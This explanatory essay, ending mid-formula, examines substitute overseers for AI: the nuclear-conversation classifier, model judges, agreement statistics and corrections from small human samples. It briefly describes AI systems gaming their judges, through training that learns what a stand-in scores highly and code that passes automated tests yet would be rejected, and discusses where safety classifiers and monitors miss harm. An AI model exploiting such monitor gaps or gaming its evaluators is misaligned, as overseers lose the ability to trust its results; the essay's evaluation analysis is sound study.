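# Substitute overseers and evaluators: when one judge can stand in for another that is unavailable

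## Why overseers are replaced and what a replacement must preserve

Oversight means watching what a person, machine or organisation does and stepping in when something goes wrong. The judge best placed to do this is often unavailable, so another has to stand in. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, employs specialists who can tell a student's question about reactor physics from an attempt to learn weapon design. These specialists do not read people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and secrecy rules forbid them to tell Anthropic everything they would look for. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier to check the conversations instead. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and this one flags conversations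 that seem to be heading towards a weapon.

In this example, the NNSA's specialists are the *original*, meaning the person, instrument or outcome whose judgement the oversight was supposed to rely on. The classifier is the *stand-in*, the person, model, measurement or procedure that judges in the original's place. *Functional equivalence* holds when the stand-in serves the oversight purpose as well as the original does, within a stated margin and for a stated set of cases, called the *declared population*. The definition refers to the purpose because agreement alone can mislead. Two judges may disagree on many single cases and still prevent the same amount of harm, or they may agree on 99 cases in 100 and disagree on the one that mattered.

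*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measures its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. To intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. Anthropic runs Claude but lacks part of the understanding that the NNSA has. The classifier is an attempt to bring that understanding and control together.

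### Why the original is missing

The plainest reason to replace an overseer is cost. A specialist who needs an hour per case cannot keep up with a thousand cases a day, so software handles the routine ones and passes the rest back to a person, which is called *escalation*. The saving can be smaller than it looks. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a paper on handing company reviews to software, gives an example in which people keep 20% of the cases. If those cases take twice the average time, they account for 40% of the original hours. If each then takes 50% longer than it used to, that rises to 60%, not counting any time spent spot-checking routine cases.

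The NNSA's reason is secrecy, which also hinders AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that much of the critical information about security protocols, weak points at facilities and threat scenarios is sensitive or classified. Developers who cannot see this information struggle to design tests for dangerous capabilities or to decide what level of capability should count as a risk.

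An original may also be out of service, as when an airliner flies with a warning system inoperative and the crew checks by hand. Consulting it may be unethical, which is why toxicologists use cell cultures and animals instead of feeding people a suspected poison to find the lethal dose. Or it may not exist yet, as with an examiner who can mark work that exceeds the ability of every living expert.

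How well anyone can test a substitute depends largely on why the original is unavailable. If the original is a costly specialist, a tester can pay the specialist to judge a few hundred randomly chosen cases and compare those judgments with the substitute's. The cases judged by both make up a *validation sample*. An original bound by secrecy can judge only the cases that both sides are allowed to see. If an instrument breaks, engineers can compare the substitute with readings from before the failure or after the repair, but neither covers the hours in between. For the poison, testers can use accidental exposures, but these are few and badly documented. If the original does not exist, no validation sample is possible, and researchers can only test the substitute on a problem that does have a competent judge and hope that the result carries over.

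### A stand-in for a judge who may not speak

The nuclear classifier falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA and Anthropic built it. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, attacking them to see what they would reveal. The agency drew on this work to compile a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive, and Anthropic turned it into the classifier.

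The second barrier to testing was that Anthropic had to protect its users' data. It therefore generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

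The original did judge a validation sample, but the conversations in it were invented. In real traffic, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. Anthropic takes this as evidence that layered tools work, which seems fair, but it is evidence only about conversations that are wrongly flagged. Those come to somebody's attention, while dangerous conversations that the classifier misses usually don't. The nearest thing to a live test of whether it catches dangerous conversations came from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know that it was running. It caught the deliberately alarming prompts they sent, but they were also only acting a part.

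Access to an original can also lapse. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that NNSA's parent, the Department of Energy, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. A classifier can keep running whatever such a review decides, but ending the partnership would remove the people who can tell when the indicators are out of date.

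Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, has a more basic complaint. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Frontier Model Forum partly supports her view, since it considers nuclear material, rather than knowledge, the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. But it also worries that a model could piece together scattered public facts about a facility's layout and operations, which requires no secrets. Even a perfect match between the classifier and the NNSA would not settle whether the purpose is worth serving in this way.

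### Information, validity, authority

Canale offers one useful breakdown of what a replacement must satisfy, based on the reviews a company carries out before it buys or builds software. Legal, security, procurement and other reviewers each read a dossier, apply a written policy and return a decision, from approval to refusal. Software can take over one of these reviews if it meets three conditions.

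The first is information, meaning that the stand-in must be allowed to see what the decision depends on. Let I(x) be everything a reviewer may observe about case x, and V(x) the set of acceptable verdicts on it. If I(x₁) = I(x₂) but V(x₁) and V(x₂) do not overlap, no reviewer can guarantee an acceptable verdict on both cases, because the same observations produce the same answer (or the same odds of each answer). Canale built such a pair from two versions of a fictional project. The text of all 26 Word documents was identical in both versions, but a separate data file listed a different due-diligence status for a supplier, which changed the correct decision from approval to a demand for rework. A human who could read only the Word documents would fail in the same way. The fix is to open the data file or let the reviewer ask for what is missing. The nuclear classifier probably has a permanent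 gap of this kind, because it cannot distinguish two conversations that differ only in a detail too secret for the indicator list.

Validity means that the stand-in's outputs meet the required quality across the declared population of cases, which must include difficult cases, cases with missing evidence, and cases that should be refused. Dropping a type of case after the stand-in has failed on it changes the task. Coverage should be reported with quality, because a stand-in that escalates every case never approves one wrongly but also decides none of them.

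A substitute has authority when someone entitled to delegate the decision has done so, within limits. Canale's tests show that a clean final record is weak evidence that a substitute will respect those limits on its own. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made 864 requests for conditional approvals, and the software enforcing its mandate rejected 466. None of the model's final decisions let through a project that should have stopped, but the software may be much of the reason it stayed within its limits.

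The three conditions barely cover systems that adapt to their judge. Unlike a dossier, an AI system trained on a stand-in's scores learns what the stand-in scores highly. A stand-in that was valid on cases from before the training may therefore not be valid on the cases the training produces.

### One review and a chain of reviews

Canale ran three models through 300 computer-generated projects, each of which had to pass five or six reviews. A review counted as a success only if the decision, the list of defects, the required actions, the authorisation and the quoted evidence were all correct. Gemini succeeded in 1,609 of 1,694 reviews (94.98%), and in every review for 230 of 299 projects (76.92%). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the two rates were 83.29% and 42.33%. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, they were 74.18% and 24.67%.

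A chain of reviews fails if any review in it fails. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, a reviewer with success rate p would complete n reviews with probability pⁿ, which for Gemini is 73% over six reviews and 77% over five. Canale warns against this multiplication, and the results support the warning. Averaged over the actual mix of projects, it predicts about 75% for Gemini, 36% for Luna and 19% for DeepSeek, each below what the model achieved. Errors clustered, with Gemini's 85 failed reviews falling in only 69 projects. Clustering raised the chain success rate here, but the size of this effect can't be calculated from a per-review rate, so anyone who needs whole chains to succeed has to measure their success directly.

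The type of failure also matters. Gemini reached the right decision in all 1,694 reviews, and each of its 85 failures was in the quoted evidence. In one, the model gave two correct values in the opposite order from the record. Under a looser rule that allows this sort of rearrangement, 284 of the 299 projects pass. An auditor who must trace each finding to its source may want the strict rule, while a manager who only wants to stop unsafe purchases may not care. One of Luna's errors, approving a contract that lacked a required data-processing agreement, was worse.

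These results don't transfer directly to a real company. The projects were synthetic, the models received the facts in a structured form, and an ordinary rule-based program given the same facts and policies passed all 1,700 reviews.

### Misses and false alarms

A single success rate also combines errors with very different consequences. Suppose a stand-in checks 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful.

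| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the judge lets through, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Overall accuracy is 97.6%, but a judge that never flags anything would still score 95%.

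People easily confuse the rate at which a classifier passes harmful conversations with the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Axios had to correct its report on the nuclear classifier, which passed 5.2% of harmful conversations. The report had first described these as harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, which made a security gap look like an inconvenience for physics students.

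How much a rate matters depends on how common harm is. At the rates in the table, if 100 of a million conversations were harmful, the stand-in would catch 90 of them and also flag roughly 20,000 harmless ones. Test sets tend to hide this. Anthropic reports that its classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It gives no counts, but if misses were the only errors and made up 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). A test of 300 or so prompts would then contain around 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 4%, so the false alarms during the Middle East news should not have been surprising.

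### The original as it should perform and as it does

The rows of the table depend on someone deciding which cases are harmful. Usually the original overseer decides, and originals make mistakes, so a stand-in that detects harm better than the original can look like a poor copy. Suppose the human expert in the invented example flags 42 of the 50 harmful cases, misses the other 8 and raises no false alarms. Suppose the stand-in catches all of those 8 but misses 5 that the expert flagged. The stand-in then misses fewer harmful cases than the expert, 5 against 8. But if the expert's verdicts are treated as correct, the stand-in misses 5 of 42 harmful cases, about 12%, and its 8 extra catches count as false alarms.

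The decision to replace a judge should rest on comparing the stand-in with how that judge performs on a normal day with a normal workload, rather than with an ideal expert. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which human overseers failed to detect wrong outputs, failed to intervene effectively, or introduced errors and biases of their own. A user who must approve every step an AI agent takes may also soon approve steps without reading them. Whether the oversight is good enough is a separate question, which should be judged against the ideal because a stand-in can match a careless reviewer without protecting anyone.

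Published tests often answer only one of these two questions. Canale scored the models against the written policy but did not measure human reviewers. Gemini's score of 94.98% therefore measures how closely it followed the policy, but the study doesn't show whether a tired procurement analyst would have done better or worse. Anthropic reports that the NNSA confirmed the labels on the test prompts, but not how often the NNSA's specialists would have agreed with each other if they had judged the same conversations separately.

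## Language models in place of human graders

Before replacing a human judge, evaluators should know how often human judges agree with each other, because no substitute can agree with all of them when they disagree. OpenAI measured this for GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation ranks two or more pieces of work on the same task, some by AI models and some by professionals, without knowing who produced which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained a language model to make them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

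A language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person is a *model judge*. Patwardhan and colleagues present the five-point shortfall in agreement as small, but don't consider the grader a full substitute and still recommend human experts. Their caution seems right. If graders chose between two pieces of work and each won half the time, random choices would produce 50% agreement. On that assumption, the experts' agreement is 21 points above chance and the model's is 16, about a quarter less. The kind of error also matters, because differences in taste between experts partly cancel out when many of them grade, while a model judge with a consistent bias repeats it in every comparison.

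### From prompt to verdict

Most model judges are general-purpose language models with a carefully written prompt. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses a prompt that instructs the model to act as a strict but fair marker of law exams. The prompt includes the facts of the case, a reference solution, the answer to be marked and a rubric. The rubric divides 100 points among ten criteria, including 20 points for reaching the right result, 15 for applying the law to the facts and 2 for formalities such as citing statutes correctly. It also describes what earns a high, middling or low score on each criterion.

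The prompt also includes conventions from human marking. For example, the model should not deduct points again for an early mistake if the rest of the answer follows soundly from it. The model returns a score and a paragraph of reasons for each criterion, then a total, which it converts to the German scale of 0 to 18. An answer needs 50 of the 100 points to pass.

Other judges compare two answers and reply A, B or tie. This gives a win rate instead of a mark, which can show that one system is better than another but not whether either is good enough.

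Model judges can respond to features that have little to do with quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie and scored their preferences from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. The order of the answers hardly mattered (0.04 at most), although earlier studies had found that it did. Formatting mattered much more, with four of the five models favouring answers with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, over the same content in plain prose (0.40 to 0.76). Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four models. The effect of length varied by model, with Meta's Llama 3.3 leaning towards longer answers (0.44) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards shorter ones (−0.12).

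Some of these biases can be corrected. Soumik asked each judge to reason step by step, fill in a rubric and judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie. This raised Claude's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Since the biases differ between models and change between generations, the results of checking one judge are weak evidence about its successor.

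### Agreement beyond luck

Raw agreement, like overall accuracy, is most misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose a human marker and a model judge each pass 90 of 100 answers but have only 4 failures in common. They agree on 88 of the 100 answers, although the model passes 6 of the 10 that the human failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
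| Human passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Human fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, or 88%. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the human on 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both judges kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. Here both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. For the program that passes everything, pₑ equals the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is 0. If both judges had failed half of the answers, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

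The number of possible verdicts also affects how often a judge and a human agree by chance. The best judge in Soumik's comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among three verdicts and agreed with human labels 71.0% of the time. Its kappa was 0.549, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.42.

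How high kappa needs to be depends on how well human experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.5 may be excellent if experts reach 0.45 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.9.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a large language model (LLM) is a better choice than hiring one more annotator (someone who labels or grades examples) like those already doing the job. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 examples that several of them have judged.

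The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining people. For each example, it calculates the share of the remaining people whose verdict matched the model's and the share whose verdict matched the left-out person's. Whoever has the larger share is closer to the group on that example. For numerical scores, the test uses distance from the others' scores instead.

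Two averages summarise the comparison. ρᶠ is the share of examples on which the model did at least as well as the person left out, and ρʰ is the share on which that person did at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

Suppose three examiners, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and a model judge mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. When Ada is left out, her verdicts and the model's are each compared with Ben's and Cleo's. If Ben and Cleo disagree on an answer, Ada and the model tie, since either verdict matches one of them. Ada comes closer than the model only when all three examiners agree and the model does not. Suppose this happens on 20 answers, which are the same 20 whoever is left out. The model comes closer when it agrees with the other two examiners and the one left out does not. Suppose this happens on 16 answers when Ada is left out, 10 when Ben is and 3 when Cleo is.

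| Left out | Examiner closer | Model closer | Tie | ρʰ | ρᶠ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 16 | 64 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.034 |
| Cleo | 20 | 3 | 77 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The model scores below all three examiners, but it is much cheaper. The test therefore subtracts a margin, ε, from the human's score. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks. The model beats an examiner if ρᶠ exceeds ρʰ − ε by more than chance would explain.

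To check whether the result could be luck, the test scores each answer as d = 1 if the examiner was closer, −1 if the model was closer and 0 for a tie. It calculates t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where d̄ is the mean of these scores, s their standard deviation and n the number of answers. For Ada, d̄ is 0.04 and s is 0.60. With ε at 0.2, t is about −2.7 and the p-value is 0.005, so a model that really trailed Ada by 0.2 would do at least this well in only about 5 samples in 1,000. With fewer than 30 answers, the t-test becomes unreliable, and Calderon and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes weaker assumptions about the data.

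Testing the model against three examiners gives it three chances to win by luck. The three tests also overlap, because each examiner's grades are part of the standard used in the other two tests. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For three examiners the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as wins. Ada's 0.005 is below 0.009, but Ben's 0.034 is above 0.018 and Cleo's 0.25 is above 0.027, so the model wins only against Ada.

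The model has therefore beaten one of the three examiners, a *winning rate*, ω, of 0.33. It fails because the test requires at least 0.5. Without the correction, it would also have beaten Ben and passed with 0.67.

Erratic examiners make the test easier to pass. In this small example, the model's only win was against Ada, who disagreed with her colleagues most often. The result also depends heavily on the margin. At 0.1 the model would have beaten nobody. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where nearly every model passed nearly everywhere with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. They recommend a larger margin for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable. That is reasonable for labelling research data, but in safety work a missed danger is no less serious because the expert charges more.

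### Who passed, and against whom

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. With a plain prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. All six passed at guessing star ratings from restaurant reviews. None passed at rating summaries or comparing chatbot conversations, although two passed on the summaries once the prompt included four worked examples. Because the models are now old, these results are more useful for understanding the test than for assessing current judges.

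The test shows only whether a model can stand in for one more annotator of the kind tested, so a model can pass without being accurate. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted word pairs into 16 types of relationship and agreed with each other only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed by matching their majority verdict on 38% of the pairs. The chatbot conversations were judged by experts, who agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict on 68% of the conversations but did not beat any of them.

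An overall result can also hide large differences between parts of a task. For images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. All of these features matter for recognising melanoma.

The test's most serious flaw for oversight appears when most cases get the same verdict. In the summary dataset, the majority of human experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5 for consistency. A judge that always answered 5 would tie with the humans on at least 89% of the summaries and pass the test without ever finding a bad one. Safety monitoring usually has the same imbalance, because most cases are harmless.

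Calderon and colleagues propose to weight each example by the inverse of how common its majority verdict is, so that each verdict has the same total weight. But with the proportions in the summary data, 100 examples would include only two with a score of 1 and two with a score of 3, and these four would dominate the result. By the paper's formula, the weighted sample is worth only about 14 equally weighted examples. A tester who cares about rare failures therefore has to collect many more of them than a random sample would contain.

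### German law exams

Law exams are a hard case for any substitute grader because human examiners disagree so much with each other. In an experiment by Hufeld (2024), cited by Nagl and colleagues, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the gap between the highest and lowest mark for an answer averaged 6.5 points on the 18-point scale.

For BenGER, Nagl and colleagues checked their judge on 45 answers to 15 exam questions. A person working without AI wrote one answer to each question, a person with AI help wrote another, and a model wrote the third. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer without knowing its origin. The question's author also marked each answer, but was not blinded to its origin. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, used the rubric described above.

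The blind reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. On the 30 answers that people wrote, with or without AI help, the judge's marks differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points.

| | 30 answers by people | 15 answers by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the blind reviewers' mean | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
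| Average distance from the reviewers' mean | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Winning rate, blind reviewers as yardstick | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Winning rate, question author as yardstick | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last row uses a variant of the alternative annotator test for cases with only one trusted expert. It checks whether the judge or a blind reviewer came closer to the question author's mark. The judge passed on answers by people, beating three of the five reviewers, but beat none on answers by models. The margin was 0.15 when the blind reviewers' marks were the reference and 0.20 when the question author's mark was. The larger margin makes a pass easier, because the test subtracts it from the human's score, though Nagl and colleagues call it stricter.

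The test was too small to provide strong evidence. Each reviewer marked between 7 and 21 of the answers, compared with the recommended 50 to 100, and with only five reviewers the winning rate can only be a multiple of 0.20. The judge's winning rate of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues therefore describe the pass as a promising direction, not an established result.

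The failure on model-written answers is uncertain for the same reason. Fifteen answers with three reviews each leave about nine answers per reviewer, so the judge could have beaten a reviewer only by winning on a large majority of them. Some of the decline may still be real, because the correlation and kappa also fell. The share of answers on which the judge was at least as close to the other blind reviewers as the left-out reviewer was fell from 62% to 41%. A smaller sample makes these measures noisier but doesn't automatically lower them. Five other models that Nagl and colleagues tried as judges also did worse on model-written answers, but they marked the same 15 answers, so their results add less evidence than five independent tests would.

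BenGER is meant to rank AI systems, but the judge passed its test only on answers written by people. When the five other judges marked the 12 systems' answers, their rankings each had a correlation of between 0.92 and 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. The marks themselves varied much more. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58% of the answers, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 passed 88%. The order of the systems is therefore more reliable than the claim that any of them would pass a German law exam, though the order could also be wrong if the judges share the same errors.

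### Wider gaps between systems

A substitute judge can rank systems in the same order as human graders and still distort the gaps between them. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) found this in *EuroExec*, with much more human marking. Their 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases, such as decisions that involve a works council in Germany. Two experts then marked each answer from six AI systems with a five-part rubric and a checklist, and ranked the answers by preference. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developer had no system among the six, then did the same job.

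By the usual measure of agreement, the model judge agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Arnal and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Two experts who ranked the same answers had a τ of 0.34, while the model judge and a single expert had a τ of 0.47. If there were no ties, the two experts would have agreed on the order of 67% of pairs, and the model judge and an expert on about 74%.

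The average rubric scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, look less reassuring.

| System | Experts | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | −0.32 |

The judge ranked the six systems in the same order as the experts, but it scored the best one higher and the worst one lower than they did. The gap between first and last was 1.10 points on the experts' scores and 1.82 on the judge's. A company that required an average of at least 3 would accept Mistral Large based on the experts' scores but reject it based on the judge's.

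Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high correlation is an artefact of this wider spread. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them leaves it unchanged. Experts' individual tastes are a more likely cause. Both experts' quirks reduce their agreement with each other, while mostly the expert's quirks reduce agreement between an expert and a consistent judge. A judge could therefore agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, without understanding the questions any better.

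Arnal and colleagues tested only one model as a judge, so other models may stretch the scale less or not at all. Statisticians can correct a judge's averages with a small sample of human verdicts, but only if some human graders are available.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have used automated tests as a stand-in for human reviewers since long before language models. These tests run a piece of code and check whether it behaves as expected. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, uses them to determine whether an AI system has solved a problem. In ordinary work, a project's maintainers review a proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

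METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared a coding benchmark's automated tests with the judgment of human maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers sometimes reject good code too, so the researchers included human-written changes as a baseline, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests*. As a hypothetical example, if maintainers accepted 80% of human-written changes known to be good and 40% of AI-written changes, the AI's adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%.

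METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that, after this kind of adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program, according to a daily.dev summary of the same title. The tests cannot detect some of these faults. They can confirm that a function returns the right number, but not that another programmer could understand or maintain it. This is a gap in what Canale calls information, and running the same tests more often would not close it.

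METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The systems had one attempt, whereas a human developer would receive the maintainers' comments and revise the change. The systems also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may differ for current systems.

Automated tests also make the opposite error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Good code that fails and bad code that passes can partly cancel out in a benchmark total, but not when a maintainer has to decide whether to merge a single change.

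## Correcting a model judge with a small sample of human verdicts

A model judge that makes mistakes can still help estimate how often a system fails, as long as people grade enough of the same outputs to measure its errors. Suppose a model judge checks 10,000 outputs from an AI system and flags 1,200 (12%) as failures. People then grade a random sample of 400 of those 10,000 outputs, called the validation sample, and find 40 failures.

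| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a failure | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| People see no failure | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The judge's miss rate is 8 in 40, or 20%, and its false alarm rate is 18 in 360, or 5%. The human verdicts alone give an estimated failure rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. A correction is useful if the other 9,600 outputs, which only the judge has evaluated, can narrow that margin. All the methods below treat the human verdicts as correct, so any mistakes in those verdicts carry over into the corrected estimates.

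### Working backwards from the error rates

The judge's flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate, then

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, here 0.80, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate, here 0.95. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

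For the example, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. As a check, 933 failures would produce about 747 correct flags, and the remaining 9,067 outputs would produce about 453 false alarms, for a total of 1,200 flags.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, introduced in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval and a rule for allocating the human labels.

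The estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, because most outputs are not failures. A false alarm rate of 7% instead of 5% would lower the estimate to 6.8%, and a rate of 3% would raise it to 11.7%. Both rates are plausible, since the 18 false alarms in 360 in the validation sample are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%. With the uncertainty in both error rates included, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, compared with 2.9 points from the human verdicts alone, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts has made the estimate slightly less precise.

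The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates failures from other outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. Dividing by J increases any error in the numerator by a third when J is 0.75 and tenfold when J is 0.1.

### Borrowing error rates from another system

If the two error rates were known exactly, the margin in the example would shrink to about 0.8 points. Measuring a judge's error rates once, with thousands of human labels, and reusing them for every later system would therefore help, but only if the judge has the same error rates on each system.

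*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the answers of two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
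| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made this much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and weakening the conclusions if it is low or differs between systems. Measuring J separately uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, and it isn't a complete safeguard. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

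*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same problem with images. Two model judges looked for wrong labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures. After correcting the verdicts with the judges' error rates on four ImageNet image sets, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%. Using error rates measured against human labels gave an estimate of 48%.

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking if they vary between the systems being judged. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a judge that answers yes-or-no questions and marks other systems by whether they agree with it. If each of those systems gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong, the judge marks every extra correct answer as a mistake and ranks the best system last.

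### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference avoids the error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the validation sample to measure how far the judge's average verdict is from the human average, then subtract the difference from the judge's average on everything else:

estimate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

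The judge flagged 1,150 of the other 9,600 outputs (12.0%) and 50 of the 400 in the sample (12.5%), where people found 10% to be failures. The estimate is therefore 12.0 − 2.5, or 9.5%. Its variance is

Var(judge − human) / n + Var(judge) / N

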